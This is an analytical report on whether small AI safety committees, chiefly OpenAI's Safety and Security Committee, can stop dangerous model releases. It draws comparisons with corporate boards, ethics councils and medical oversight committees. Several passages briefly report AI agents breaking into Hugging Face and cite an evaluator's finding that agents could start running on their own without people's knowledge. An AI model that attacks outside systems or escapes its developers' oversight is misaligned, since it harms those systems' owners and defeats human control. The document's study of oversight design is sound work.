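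Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined. As concessions, Altman accepted an investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024.

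After Friday the board had only four members, so D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had enough votes to keep Altman out when Sutskever changed sides. But if they had held out, they might soon have been governing a company with almost no staff.

The dispute was about Altman's honesty with the board, including what he had told directors about safety reviews, not about whether to release a particular model. Shear wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. WilmerHale's investigation later reached a similar conclusion. The case is therefore better evidence about dismissing a popular chief executive than about delaying a product.

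A board can still have good reason to dismiss a chief executive for dishonesty about safety. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer asked law professor David Schizer to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct. His answer rested on that assumption and doesn't show that Altman did this.

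### Lack of allies or lack of explanation?

One reading of the crisis is that a small board without allies lost to the people who controlled the money and the work. The directors could choose the chief executive but couldn't make engineers stay, and Microsoft's job offer let employees leave without losing their income. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which gave them a financial reason to want the crisis over.

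Another reading is that the board lost its authority because it explained itself badly. It accused Altman of dishonesty without offering proof, even though it had some. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had given the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, with much of the evidence coming from Murati. Toner said the directors had kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

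WilmerHale's review supports parts of both readings. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond, and that they had not expected the decision to destabilise the company. These findings make the board look careless, but they also show how much it depended on people it had not consulted.

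The board's decision might not have held even if the directors had explained it better. Sutskever and Murati knew the evidence better than almost anyone, and both signed the employees' letter. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, later testified that she had thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Employees who thought this had a reason to support him whether or not they believed the board. Still, the directors' silence made it much easier for staff to assume that the charges were weak.

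Employees also had to accept far more when the board dismissed Altman than they would if a release were delayed. They probably wouldn't threaten to quit over three weeks of extra testing, but they might over a year-long halt that reduced the value of their shares. The SSC could cite OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, which the 2023 board did not have, but those agreements can't stop engineers from quitting.

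### Advisers at Axon and Google

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018. Its members could advise the company but not forbid anything. In June 2019 they recommended against putting facial recognition on the company's police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. The decision held for more than six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise the faces of people on a watch list. By then, most of the members who gave the 2019 advice had left the board.

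In spring 2022, Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against a small police trial of Taser-equipped drones. On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for use in schools. The board objected publicly the same day. Smith paused the project on June 5, and the next day nine board members announced that they were resigning over the dispute.

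The vote did not stop Smith from announcing the plan, but the public dispute apparently helped to stop the project, at least for a time. Schools and civil liberties groups had also objected, so the ethics board was not solely responsible. Members can resign only once, and after most of the board had left, Axon no longer had to face the same critics when it considered its next product.

Google's external ethics council never had a chance to refuse anything. The company announced eight members on March 26, 2019, and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before its first meeting.

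Google's employees therefore had more influence than its advisers, just as OpenAI's employees had more than its directors in 2023. But neither group of employees was defending a dangerous product. Staff can also strengthen a safety committee, particularly if they agree that a model isn't ready and refuse to work on its launch.

### Halts that management chose

Managers also hold back releases themselves. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's planned release of a model's weights, which would let anyone run and modify the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that he wanted more safety tests and gave no new date. OpenAI could not have withdrawn the model once people had copied it. It released the model on August 5, about three weeks later than planned.

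This could have been one of the two delays Kolter described. Altman said his team needed more time, but an executive may announce a delay that a committee asked for. If the SSC asked for this one, the public record credits management with the committee's work.

Astra's slowdown is better documented. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its largest training work for two weeks. On the night of August 6, it concluded it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security requirements and a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not meet them.

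Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. A White House official said OpenAI had told the government about it voluntarily. The decision also added about 20% in computing overhead through the company's new monitoring, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

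On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back. It released Astra six days later, on September 3. Later that month, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that there had been another halt, which was likely to delay GPT-6.1.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

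| Announced | What management held back | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | About three weeks beyond the planned launch |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Released 27 days after the announcement |
| November 30, 2026 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, until January |

Management can act quickly because it sees the test results first and controls the engineers. OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion. Part-time directors would have struggled to act that fast. Management can also stop work long before a release. Anthropic's delay began before the model existed, when a committee that reviewed only finished models would have had nothing to vote on.

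But the people who choose a halt can usually end it too. OpenAI decided that Astra was too dangerous to develop under its existing controls, chose the new controls, and then judged them good enough. That judgment may have been right. An oversight body matters most when management wants to go ahead and the body disagrees, and none of these halts shows what would happen then.

A halt may also achieve less than its length suggests. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The extra time could still help if the company used it to fix known security problems.

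### Why a committee might rarely refuse

Two formal delays in about 20 months may sound like very few, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many models the SSC reviewed. If it reviewed 20, it delayed 10% of them. If it reviewed 50, it delayed 4%. Even the exact rate would not show whether the committee was doing its job well, because a low rate can have several causes:

- **Deterrence.** Managers fix or withdraw dangerous models because they expect the committee to refuse them.
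- **Good preparation.** Managers would have fixed the models anyway, so the committee finds little to object to.
- **A rubber stamp.** The committee approves almost everything, including models it should stop.

Suppose two companies each develop 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous at first. At the first company, managers fix 18 before the review and the committee stops the other two. At the second, managers fix none, and the committee stops two and approves the other 18. Outsiders would see two refusals at each company, but the second would have released 18 dangerous models and the first none.

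A count of refusals would also leave out risky decisions that never reach the committee, such as those about the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews requests to spy on suspected foreign agents, shows how much an institution's record can depend on what it counts. The court works in secret and usually hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications, or about 0.03%, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

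In 2013 Reggie Walton, the presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, told the Senate that 24.4% of the matters before the court over three months had changed substantially after its questions or other action. The federal courts later began publishing more detailed figures. In 2017, judges modified 391 of the 1,614 applications they considered, denied 50 in part and denied 26 completely, so 29% did not go through as the government had proposed.

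The SSC's requests for more data resemble these changes. They are evidence that the committee doesn't simply sign whatever management sends, particularly if the answers led to better safeguards. The evidence is weaker if the company only supplied a missing table and then released the same model.

A reviewer who asks questions can still miss a bad application. The surveillance court approved all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications, which had left the judges without important facts.

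### Records that would help

Some records could separate the explanations for a low refusal rate.

| Record | Deterrence | Good preparation | Rubber stamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managers' messages before a review | They fix problems because they expect the committee to object | They fix problems without regard to the committee | They treat approval as a formality |
| The committee's questions and the answers | Questions sometimes change the release plan | Questions are demanding, but the first answers are usually good enough | Questions are few, and weak answers get no follow-up |
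| Staff warnings about a model | Managers settle most of them before the review | Managers settle most of them before the review | The committee approves models despite serious unsettled warnings |
| Problems after release | Few that the file could have revealed | Few that the file could have revealed | Several that the file could have revealed |

Deterrence and good preparation are the hardest to tell apart, because they differ only in what managers would have done without the committee. The August slowdown fits both explanations. OpenAI may have strengthened Astra's safeguards because its own framework required it, because it expected the SSC to refuse the model otherwise, or both. Only messages from the time could show which, and executives might avoid writing them if they expected outsiders to read them.

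OpenAI could publish less sensitive records, such as how many models the SSC reviewed, how many it delayed and for how long, and how many changed after its questions. After fixing a problem, OpenAI could also name the delayed model and explain the delay. None of this would require publishing instructions for misusing a model. Outsiders could then judge the company by results they can verify, as Christiano proposed.

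Sharma also suggested that when an executive overrides a pause, the company should record who made the decision and why before releasing the model. Otherwise, executives could release it first and work out their reasons later. Unlike a count of refusals, this record would show whether a refusal had held.

OpenAI could publish some of this in the annual public report on its progress toward its mission, which its restructuring agreements require. It had not published the first report by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked it to include when and how the SSC had delayed releases or required safeguards. The agreements do not specifically require those details. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires so little disclosure.

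## What do medical ethics and trial-monitoring committees show?

For decades, medicine has relied on small committees to stop dangerous work. An institutional review board decides whether a study on people may begin, and a data monitoring committee follows a trial's results and can recommend ending it early. Many of these committees are about as small as OpenAI's SSC, so they are some evidence of what a few part-time members can do.

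### The rules for review boards

eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards* (1981) contains the US rules for studies of drugs, medical devices and other products that the FDA regulates. A review board needs at least five members, who can't all belong to one profession. They must include a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no connection to the institution, though one person can be both the nonscientist and the outsider.

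A majority of an institutional review board's members must attend, including at least one nonscientist, and a study needs approval from a majority of those present. A member with a conflict of interest may answer the board's questions but may not otherwise take part in the review. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that a board can lose its quorum when such members leave the room.

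Requiring a particular kind of member to attend broadens the review but makes the board easier to disable. The hypothetical committee of five described earlier could act 99% of the time. If it needed its only nonscientist at every meeting, it could act only 90% of the time. Like Delaware law, the FDA lets boards appoint alternates in advance, with qualifications comparable to those of the members they replace. If the nonscientist had an equally reliable alternate, the committee could again act 99% of the time.

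A study may not begin until the board approves it, except in narrow cases such as a life-threatening emergency. Officials at a hospital or university can block a study that the board has approved, but they can't allow one that it has refused. The board can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

If a board refuses a study, the FDA still allows the company to take it to another board, but the second board should receive the first one's written reasons.

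### Few refusals, many changes

Review boards rarely refuse a study outright. In Britain, where they are called research ethics committees, they refused 5% of the applications that went to full committees in 2015 and sent 71% back for changes, according to Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues (2016), in *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* They later approved 99.9% of those they had sent back. Of 608 drug trials in the year to March 2024, the committees eventually approved 94% and refused 4%, according to the Health Research Authority's *Annual report Research Ethics Committees (RECs) England*.

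Refusals are also rare in the United States. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* describes a 1984 study of one hospital's board, which refused none of 168 new proposals in a year. It deferred 13, of which the researchers revised nine and dropped four. A count of refusals would therefore miss some studies that the board in effect stopped. The AAUP's *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research* cites a larger study in which boards rejected few proposals but approved fewer than 20% as submitted.

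Small size doesn't seem to explain the low refusal rates. English committees aim for 15 members, three times the American minimum, and they rarely refuse either.

The SSC's two formal delays and many requests for more data would not look unusual beside these figures. But a high rate of changes is weak evidence that a committee protects anyone. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a study of applications that were not approved at first review. In 87% of them, the problems included procedural violations, missing information, inconsistencies, or grammar and spelling errors.

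A better test is to give many boards the same flawed studies, as Goldman and Katz did in 1982. They asked 32 university boards to review three proposals, and 22 took part. Each proposal had serious ethical problems, a flawed design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies summary, a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms, but they did not consistently identify the same defects. One board's chair replied that judging a study's scientific design was not part of the board's job.

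### Members with industry ties

Federal rules bar review board members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflict of interest, but some do it anyway. For *Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (2006), Campbell and colleagues surveyed 893 board members at 100 American academic institutions, and about two-thirds replied. Of those who replied, 36% had had at least one financial tie to industry in the previous year. 15% reported that their board had reviewed a study sponsored by a company they had ties to or by one of its competitors.

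Of the 62 voting members in that position, 65% said they never voted on such studies and 19% said they always did. Counting nonvoting members too, 23% of those with a conflict never told a board official about it. Rule-breaking could be more common than reported, since people may not admit to it. But unlike the research on drug advisory committees, the survey did not test whether these members voted differently from their colleagues, and 86% of respondents thought a colleague's ties had never improperly influenced a decision.

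Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of American boards for *Members of the Same Club*. His findings suggest why the ban often fails. Members frequently decided for themselves whether to step aside, and some had conflicts that no financial form would reveal, such as wanting to help a colleague whose study was under review, or competing with that colleague.

### The device that didn't exist

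In 2008 and 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested whether review boards would notice a fraud. As Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research*, the investigators invented a medical company, a researcher with a counterfeit licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They then sent three commercial review boards a plan to test the device on people.

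One board approved the plan by seven votes to none. It recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe" and accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared it for sale. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance. A member of one of the other two boards called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Those two boards asked for so much evidence, including results from animal tests that had never happened, that the investigators gave up.

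Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, which announced soon afterwards that it would close. BioWorld reported that Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, argued that boards did not have to check applicants' credentials but said Coast had changed its policy.

All seven members made the same mistake because they relied on the same false document, as in Dietrich and List's model. The boards that rejected the plan avoided the mistake by asking for the evidence behind the company's claims. But they didn't uncover the fraud either, and none of the three boards questioned the researcher's fake licence.

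The test can't show how common such failures are, because it covered only three boards, which the investigators had chosen partly for their light paperwork. The investigators also set up a fake review board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan for a study involving invasive surgery, which suggests that companies might shop for an easy review.

Government inspectors are unlikely to find a lax review board quickly. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counted about 2,300 boards in the United States and noted that one federal agency aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. A lax board could now affect many more studies, because a small number of independent boards review nearly half of investigational research, according to BioPharm International's *IRBs Need More Monitoring*.

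### Committees that know more than the company

A data monitoring committee usually has three to seven members, mostly doctors who specialise in the disease, along with at least one statistician. In many drug trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. A separate statistician prepares "unblinded" results that compare the two groups, and the committee discusses them without the sponsor present. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* notes that the committee is often the only group that can see these results during the trial.

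This reverses the usual information asymmetry, because the committee knows more than management. Executives can't slant a briefing on results they haven't seen.

A monitoring committee has less formal power than the SSC. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) explains that the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor then decides. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) says FDA regulations require such a committee only for certain emergency research without patients' consent. But a sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths would take a large risk, since review boards could suspend the study and the FDA could put it on hold.

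### How large a difference justifies stopping?

Checking a trial's results repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level will wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. Testing four times as the results come in, and stopping at the first positive result, raises that to about 13%. Committees therefore agree before the trial how large a difference would justify stopping at each look. In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used set of these stopping boundaries, which are very strict at first and become easier to cross as evidence accumulates.

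Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo in two groups of equal size. It will end after 400 deaths, and the committee looks at the results after every 100. If the drug has no effect on survival, each death is about equally likely to be in either group. The committee measures how surprising the split is with a number called z, which is the difference in deaths divided by the square root of the total.

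If the first 100 deaths split 60 to 40, z is 20 divided by 10, or 2. That would be significant in a single test, where the threshold is 1.96, but the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at the first of four looks is 4.05, so the trial continues.

| Deaths so far | Boundary for z | Chance of so large a z at this look if the drug has no effect | Smallest split that crosses the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
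| 100 | 4.05 | 0.005% | 71 to 29 |
| 200 | 2.86 | 0.4% | 121 to 79 |
| 300 | 2.34 | 1.9% | 171 to 129 |
| 400 | 2.02 | 4.3% | 221 to 179 |

In this example, the trial stops only if the gap reaches 42 deaths at one of the four looks. That gap is overwhelming evidence among 100 deaths but only just convincing among 400. The four boundaries keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

A committee can depart from its stopping boundaries, and its members also consider side effects and results from other trials. Committees often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, so that patients don't keep dying while the committee waits for near-certainty.

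### The heart drugs that caused deaths

In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in patients who had survived a heart attack. These heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by a US government health institute, began testing this assumption in 1987. It compared the drugs with a placebo only in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed.

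In September 1988 the trial's monitoring board saw 19 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests in one group and three in the other. It knew the groups only by code, considered the numbers too small to act on, and let the trial continue. By the following spring there were 33 in the group taking the drugs and nine in the other. In April 1989 the board recommended stopping two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, and the institute did so. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients taking these two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

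The drugs had corrected the patients' heart rhythms but more than doubled their risk of death. Doctors who treated patients one at a time could easily miss this, because heart attack survivors often died anyway. The board could see the increased risk because it could compare the number of deaths with those in a control group.

CAST's sponsor was a public body with no drug to sell, but companies also obey such committees. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, when the monitoring committee for its main trial reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer heard from the committee on December 2, 2006, and announced the same day that it was abandoning the drug.

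### Does the comparison hold for AI?

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) mentions proposals for medical-style review boards for AI and describes medical boards as "proven" to make research safer for its subjects. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, since the GAO was still calling on the government to examine the boards' effectiveness in 2023.

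*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that review boards have a more basic limit. They focus on a study's direct effects on participants, and much less on what others later do with the research. The US rules tell boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. If researchers tested whether an AI model helped volunteers plan a biological attack, a board that followed this rule would consider whether the test might harm the volunteers but not whether the results might help a terrorist, which is the kind of question an AI safety committee exists to ask.

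Monitoring committees are a closer match because they judge evidence of harm, but the trials they oversee measure outcomes such as deaths. AI developers measure how models behave in tests, which is more like measuring heart rhythm in CAST. A model can pass these tests and still cause harm once people use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies uncertainty about these later effects as a particular difficulty in release decisions.

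Tests are especially weak evidence about rare harms. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 realistic tests, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that answered 100 million similar requests a day could give up to about 30,000 dangerous answers. A committee also can't wait until 100 catastrophes have happened before its first review.

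Some AI dangers can be studied with a control group. In an experiment that OpenAI published in January 2024, 100 people worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such an experiment is much harder to design for the danger that a model escapes its developer's control. RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance* reports that a trade association for device makers told the FDA that some medical trials also have no control group.

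AI committees have much less legal backing than review boards do. Even the SSC relies mainly on OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level risk committees at only three of 12 developers, and concluded that chief executives usually kept substantial discretion over whether to release a model.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that some regulatory frameworks require companies to give their reasons for a release. It also describes proposals for safety cases, in which a developer argues that a model is safe enough. A safety case would give a committee specific claims to check. But the developer writes it, so a committee that didn't ask for the underlying evidence could repeat Coast's mistake.

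Monitoring committees have influence without a veto, so seeing the evidence first may matter more than having legal power. The comparison with AI is weakest on this point. A drug company can run a trial without knowing which patients took its drug, but an AI developer needs its test results to build and fix the model, so its executives normally see them first.

Drug companies also expect to be stopped sometimes. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and a trial's written plan usually says how it could end early. An AI company is more likely to plan on releasing its model eventually, and it may have announced a date before the committee votes. Monitoring committees agree on their thresholds for stopping a trial before they see any results, whereas OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient before it had published a standard for models that dangerous.

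The comparison works best for a model that runs on the company's own servers and reaches the public in stages. A committee could follow reports of misuse among the first users and stop the release before it reached everyone, much as CAST's board protected patients who had not yet joined the trial. If a company publishes the model's weights, it can't recall the copies, so a committee has to stop the release before it starts, as a review board does with a trial.

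## Which rules make a small committee harder to disable?

Most of the ways a safety committee can fail have a known remedy, and few of the remedies cost much money. But they take time, require the company to disclose more, or limit what executives can do, so a company is unlikely to adopt them unless it wants the committee to work.

### No release without recorded approval

When a model can't be released without the committee's written approval, nobody can speed up its release by keeping the committee from meeting. Drug regulators and medical review boards use this rule, and OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general seem to give its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) something similar. In the earlier example of a five-member committee, losing two members barely changed the share of dangerous models released under this rule, but nearly doubled it without the rule.

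The drawback is that a depleted committee delays far more safe models. Sharma suggested that before approving a launch, a company should have its finance chief work out what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customer contracts and pay. A company that discovers during a halt that it can't afford the delay will be tempted to end it early.

A company can also avoid the rule by not calling something a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only some of the risks from models used internally. An approval rule with that scope might not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. A broader rule could require approval for dangerous internal tests, though part-time directors would probably have to approve them by category.

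Schuett and colleagues suggest that if the company's board can overrule the committee, it should need the same majority as the committee had. If the committee voted four to one to halt a release, 80% of the board would have to vote to go ahead. They point out that even a binding decision can't force a company to comply. The worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, which a company might accept if the release were profitable enough.

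### Keeping seats filled

A required minimum number of members keeps a committee from slowly shrinking, but only if falling below the minimum has consequences. OpenAI met its deadline for a second nonprofit-only director, while Anthropic's trust, which had no such deadline, reached its board majority about 17 months later than it could have. This may be because only OpenAI had to answer to public officials, though two cases are weak evidence.

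Automatic succession goes further. If a seat stayed empty for 60 days, for example, the remaining members could fill it, or someone named in advance could take it. A weaker version lets members stay on after their terms end. That rule kept Mark Robbins at the Merit Systems Protection Board for an extra year, but it didn't fill the board's empty seats.

Deadlines for appointing members can lead to hurried choices, and a hostile board could use one to install a friendly member, so it matters who makes the appointment. Schuett and colleagues think a committee is more independent if it chooses its own later members. They would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never because of a substantive decision.

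Named alternates cover recusals and short absences. With one vacancy and one recusal, the hypothetical committee of five could act 73% of the time. One equally reliable alternate would raise this to 95%, and two to 99%. The evidence for alternates is mostly this arithmetic, plus their long use on corporate committees and medical review boards. But to be useful at short notice, an alternate has to read the same secret files as the members, which increases the risk of leaks.

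An alternate is safer than a proxy because she judges the evidence herself instead of casting an absent member's vote. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, does not allow proxy voting.

### Staff, money and a lawyer

Part-time members need people who work for them and not for the executives they oversee. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish specific figures on the support it gives the SSC, including funding, personnel and access to its technology, and to say whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. An independent lawyer would matter most in a dispute over the committee's powers, since the company's lawyers might advise that the committee had none.

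A committee is harder to disable if the company can't easily cut off its money. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron scandal, US law has let the audit committees of listed companies hire their own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. Meta put $130 million for its Oversight Board into a separate trust, which funds a company that pays the board's members. Meta therefore can't easily cut the board's budget during a dispute, although the trust eventually needs more money.

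Ten specialists paid $1 million each would cost $10 million a year. According to Not For Private Gain, the OpenAI Foundation planned in March to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, so the specialists would cost at most 1% of that. Finding them would be harder than paying them, because the people who can read the logs of a dangerous test are the people AI companies most want to hire.

The evidence that staff improve decisions is indirect. The two medical review boards that rejected the government's fake device in 2009 did so by demanding the evidence behind its claims, and someone needs time to read such evidence.

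### Talking to employees

In 2024, OpenAI announced that its leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations. A right to question employees would let members check those briefings. The commitments published by the Delaware Department of Justice give the nonprofit access to the commercial company's employees, but they don't specify whether the SSC can interview employees in private or whether management can choose who attends. The best evidence that such a right would help is only an anecdote, the hallway conversation about the GPT-4 test in India.

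Schuett and colleagues thought a board could also be a trusted contact for whistleblowers if employees knew about it and at least one member had relevant experience. They called the role very promising but warned that it "could easily make things worse". A clumsy inquiry might reveal who had complained. Managers may also become less open with a committee that bypasses them.

Employees need to know that they won't lose their jobs for answering questions. Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A similar rule for contact with directors could let any employee speak to the SSC without permission and forbid the company from punishing them for honest answers.

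### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of to executives. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes it as the last of three lines of defence. At an AI company, the engineers who build a model would be the first line, the safety staff who advise and challenge them would be the second, and the auditors would check both. Before the Hugging Face incident, for example, auditors might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring software wasn't running on its hacking tests.

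Schuett cites studies of other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. The evidence is mostly correlational, and well-run companies may be more likely to invest in good auditors. He also says that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice.

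Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compared three kinds of audit:

| What auditors check | Cost and delay to releases | How quickly findings go out of date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model, such as its dangerous abilities and its refusals | High | Quickly |
| The systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring | Medium | More slowly |
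| Governance, such as release approvals, escalation and overrides | Low | Slowest |

A committee could learn whether its own powers work from the cheapest kind of audit, in which auditors check, for instance, whether any model was released before the committee approved it. Checks of the model itself have to be much more frequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so the findings of an annual audit could be three releases old before the next audit.

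OpenAI would also have to decide which board receives the reports. Internal auditors normally report to a company's audit committee, which at OpenAI would belong to the commercial board. The SSC's chair is entitled to safety information that the commercial directors receive, so he should see the reports, but only after the board of the company he oversees has received them. It would be simpler for the auditors to report to both the audit committee and the SSC.

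### Embedded outside evaluators

Unlike internal auditors, embedded evaluators work inside the company but are employed by another organisation, so they can give a committee evidence that management hasn't selected. Until recently, such evaluators had little freedom. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. In September, both Anthropic and Sam Altman promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

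Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement with METR under which Anthropic could require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, and METR could say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the organisations got less access than Altman had promised. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacted Apollo's team, the team had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for such work, that the assessors could ask to speak to more people, and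 that it expected to deepen these relationships.

Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz quoted the rules on what they may publish in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

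The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are the most useful for the SSC. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly. OpenAI still decides which access requests to grant, but Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. The pilot lasts only six weeks, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

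Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Paying evaluators can compromise them, and there is no settled way to fund them independently. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in models reaching the market. Transluce avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

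Evaluators with deep access have already given useful warnings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for a report it published in the first half of 2026. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people's knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Evaluators can't halt anything themselves, so someone who can has to read their reports in time.

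*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Delaying publication is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but assessors should tell the committee at once, since a release could otherwise go ahead before the committee knows about the flaw.

### Thresholds in advance and refusals in public

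A committee is harder to talk out of a halt if it decides in advance what would justify one. Medical monitoring committees do this. OpenAI didn't set such criteria for Astra, and Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising safeguards "at the moment of need". Sharma would also require a company to specify what must change before work can restart, which would stop management from ending a halt by declaring the problem solved.

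Fixed thresholds have two drawbacks. Developers may learn to pass the tests without making the model safer, and nobody can write a threshold for a danger they haven't imagined. The SSC's power to halt a model that has crossed no threshold addresses the second problem. The thresholds are then a minimum, and the committee can ask for more.

Publishing each use of the halting power, as Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to do, would also make it harder for management to quietly ignore a halt. At Axon, the ethics board's public objection helped stop the Taser drones after its private vote had failed to do so.

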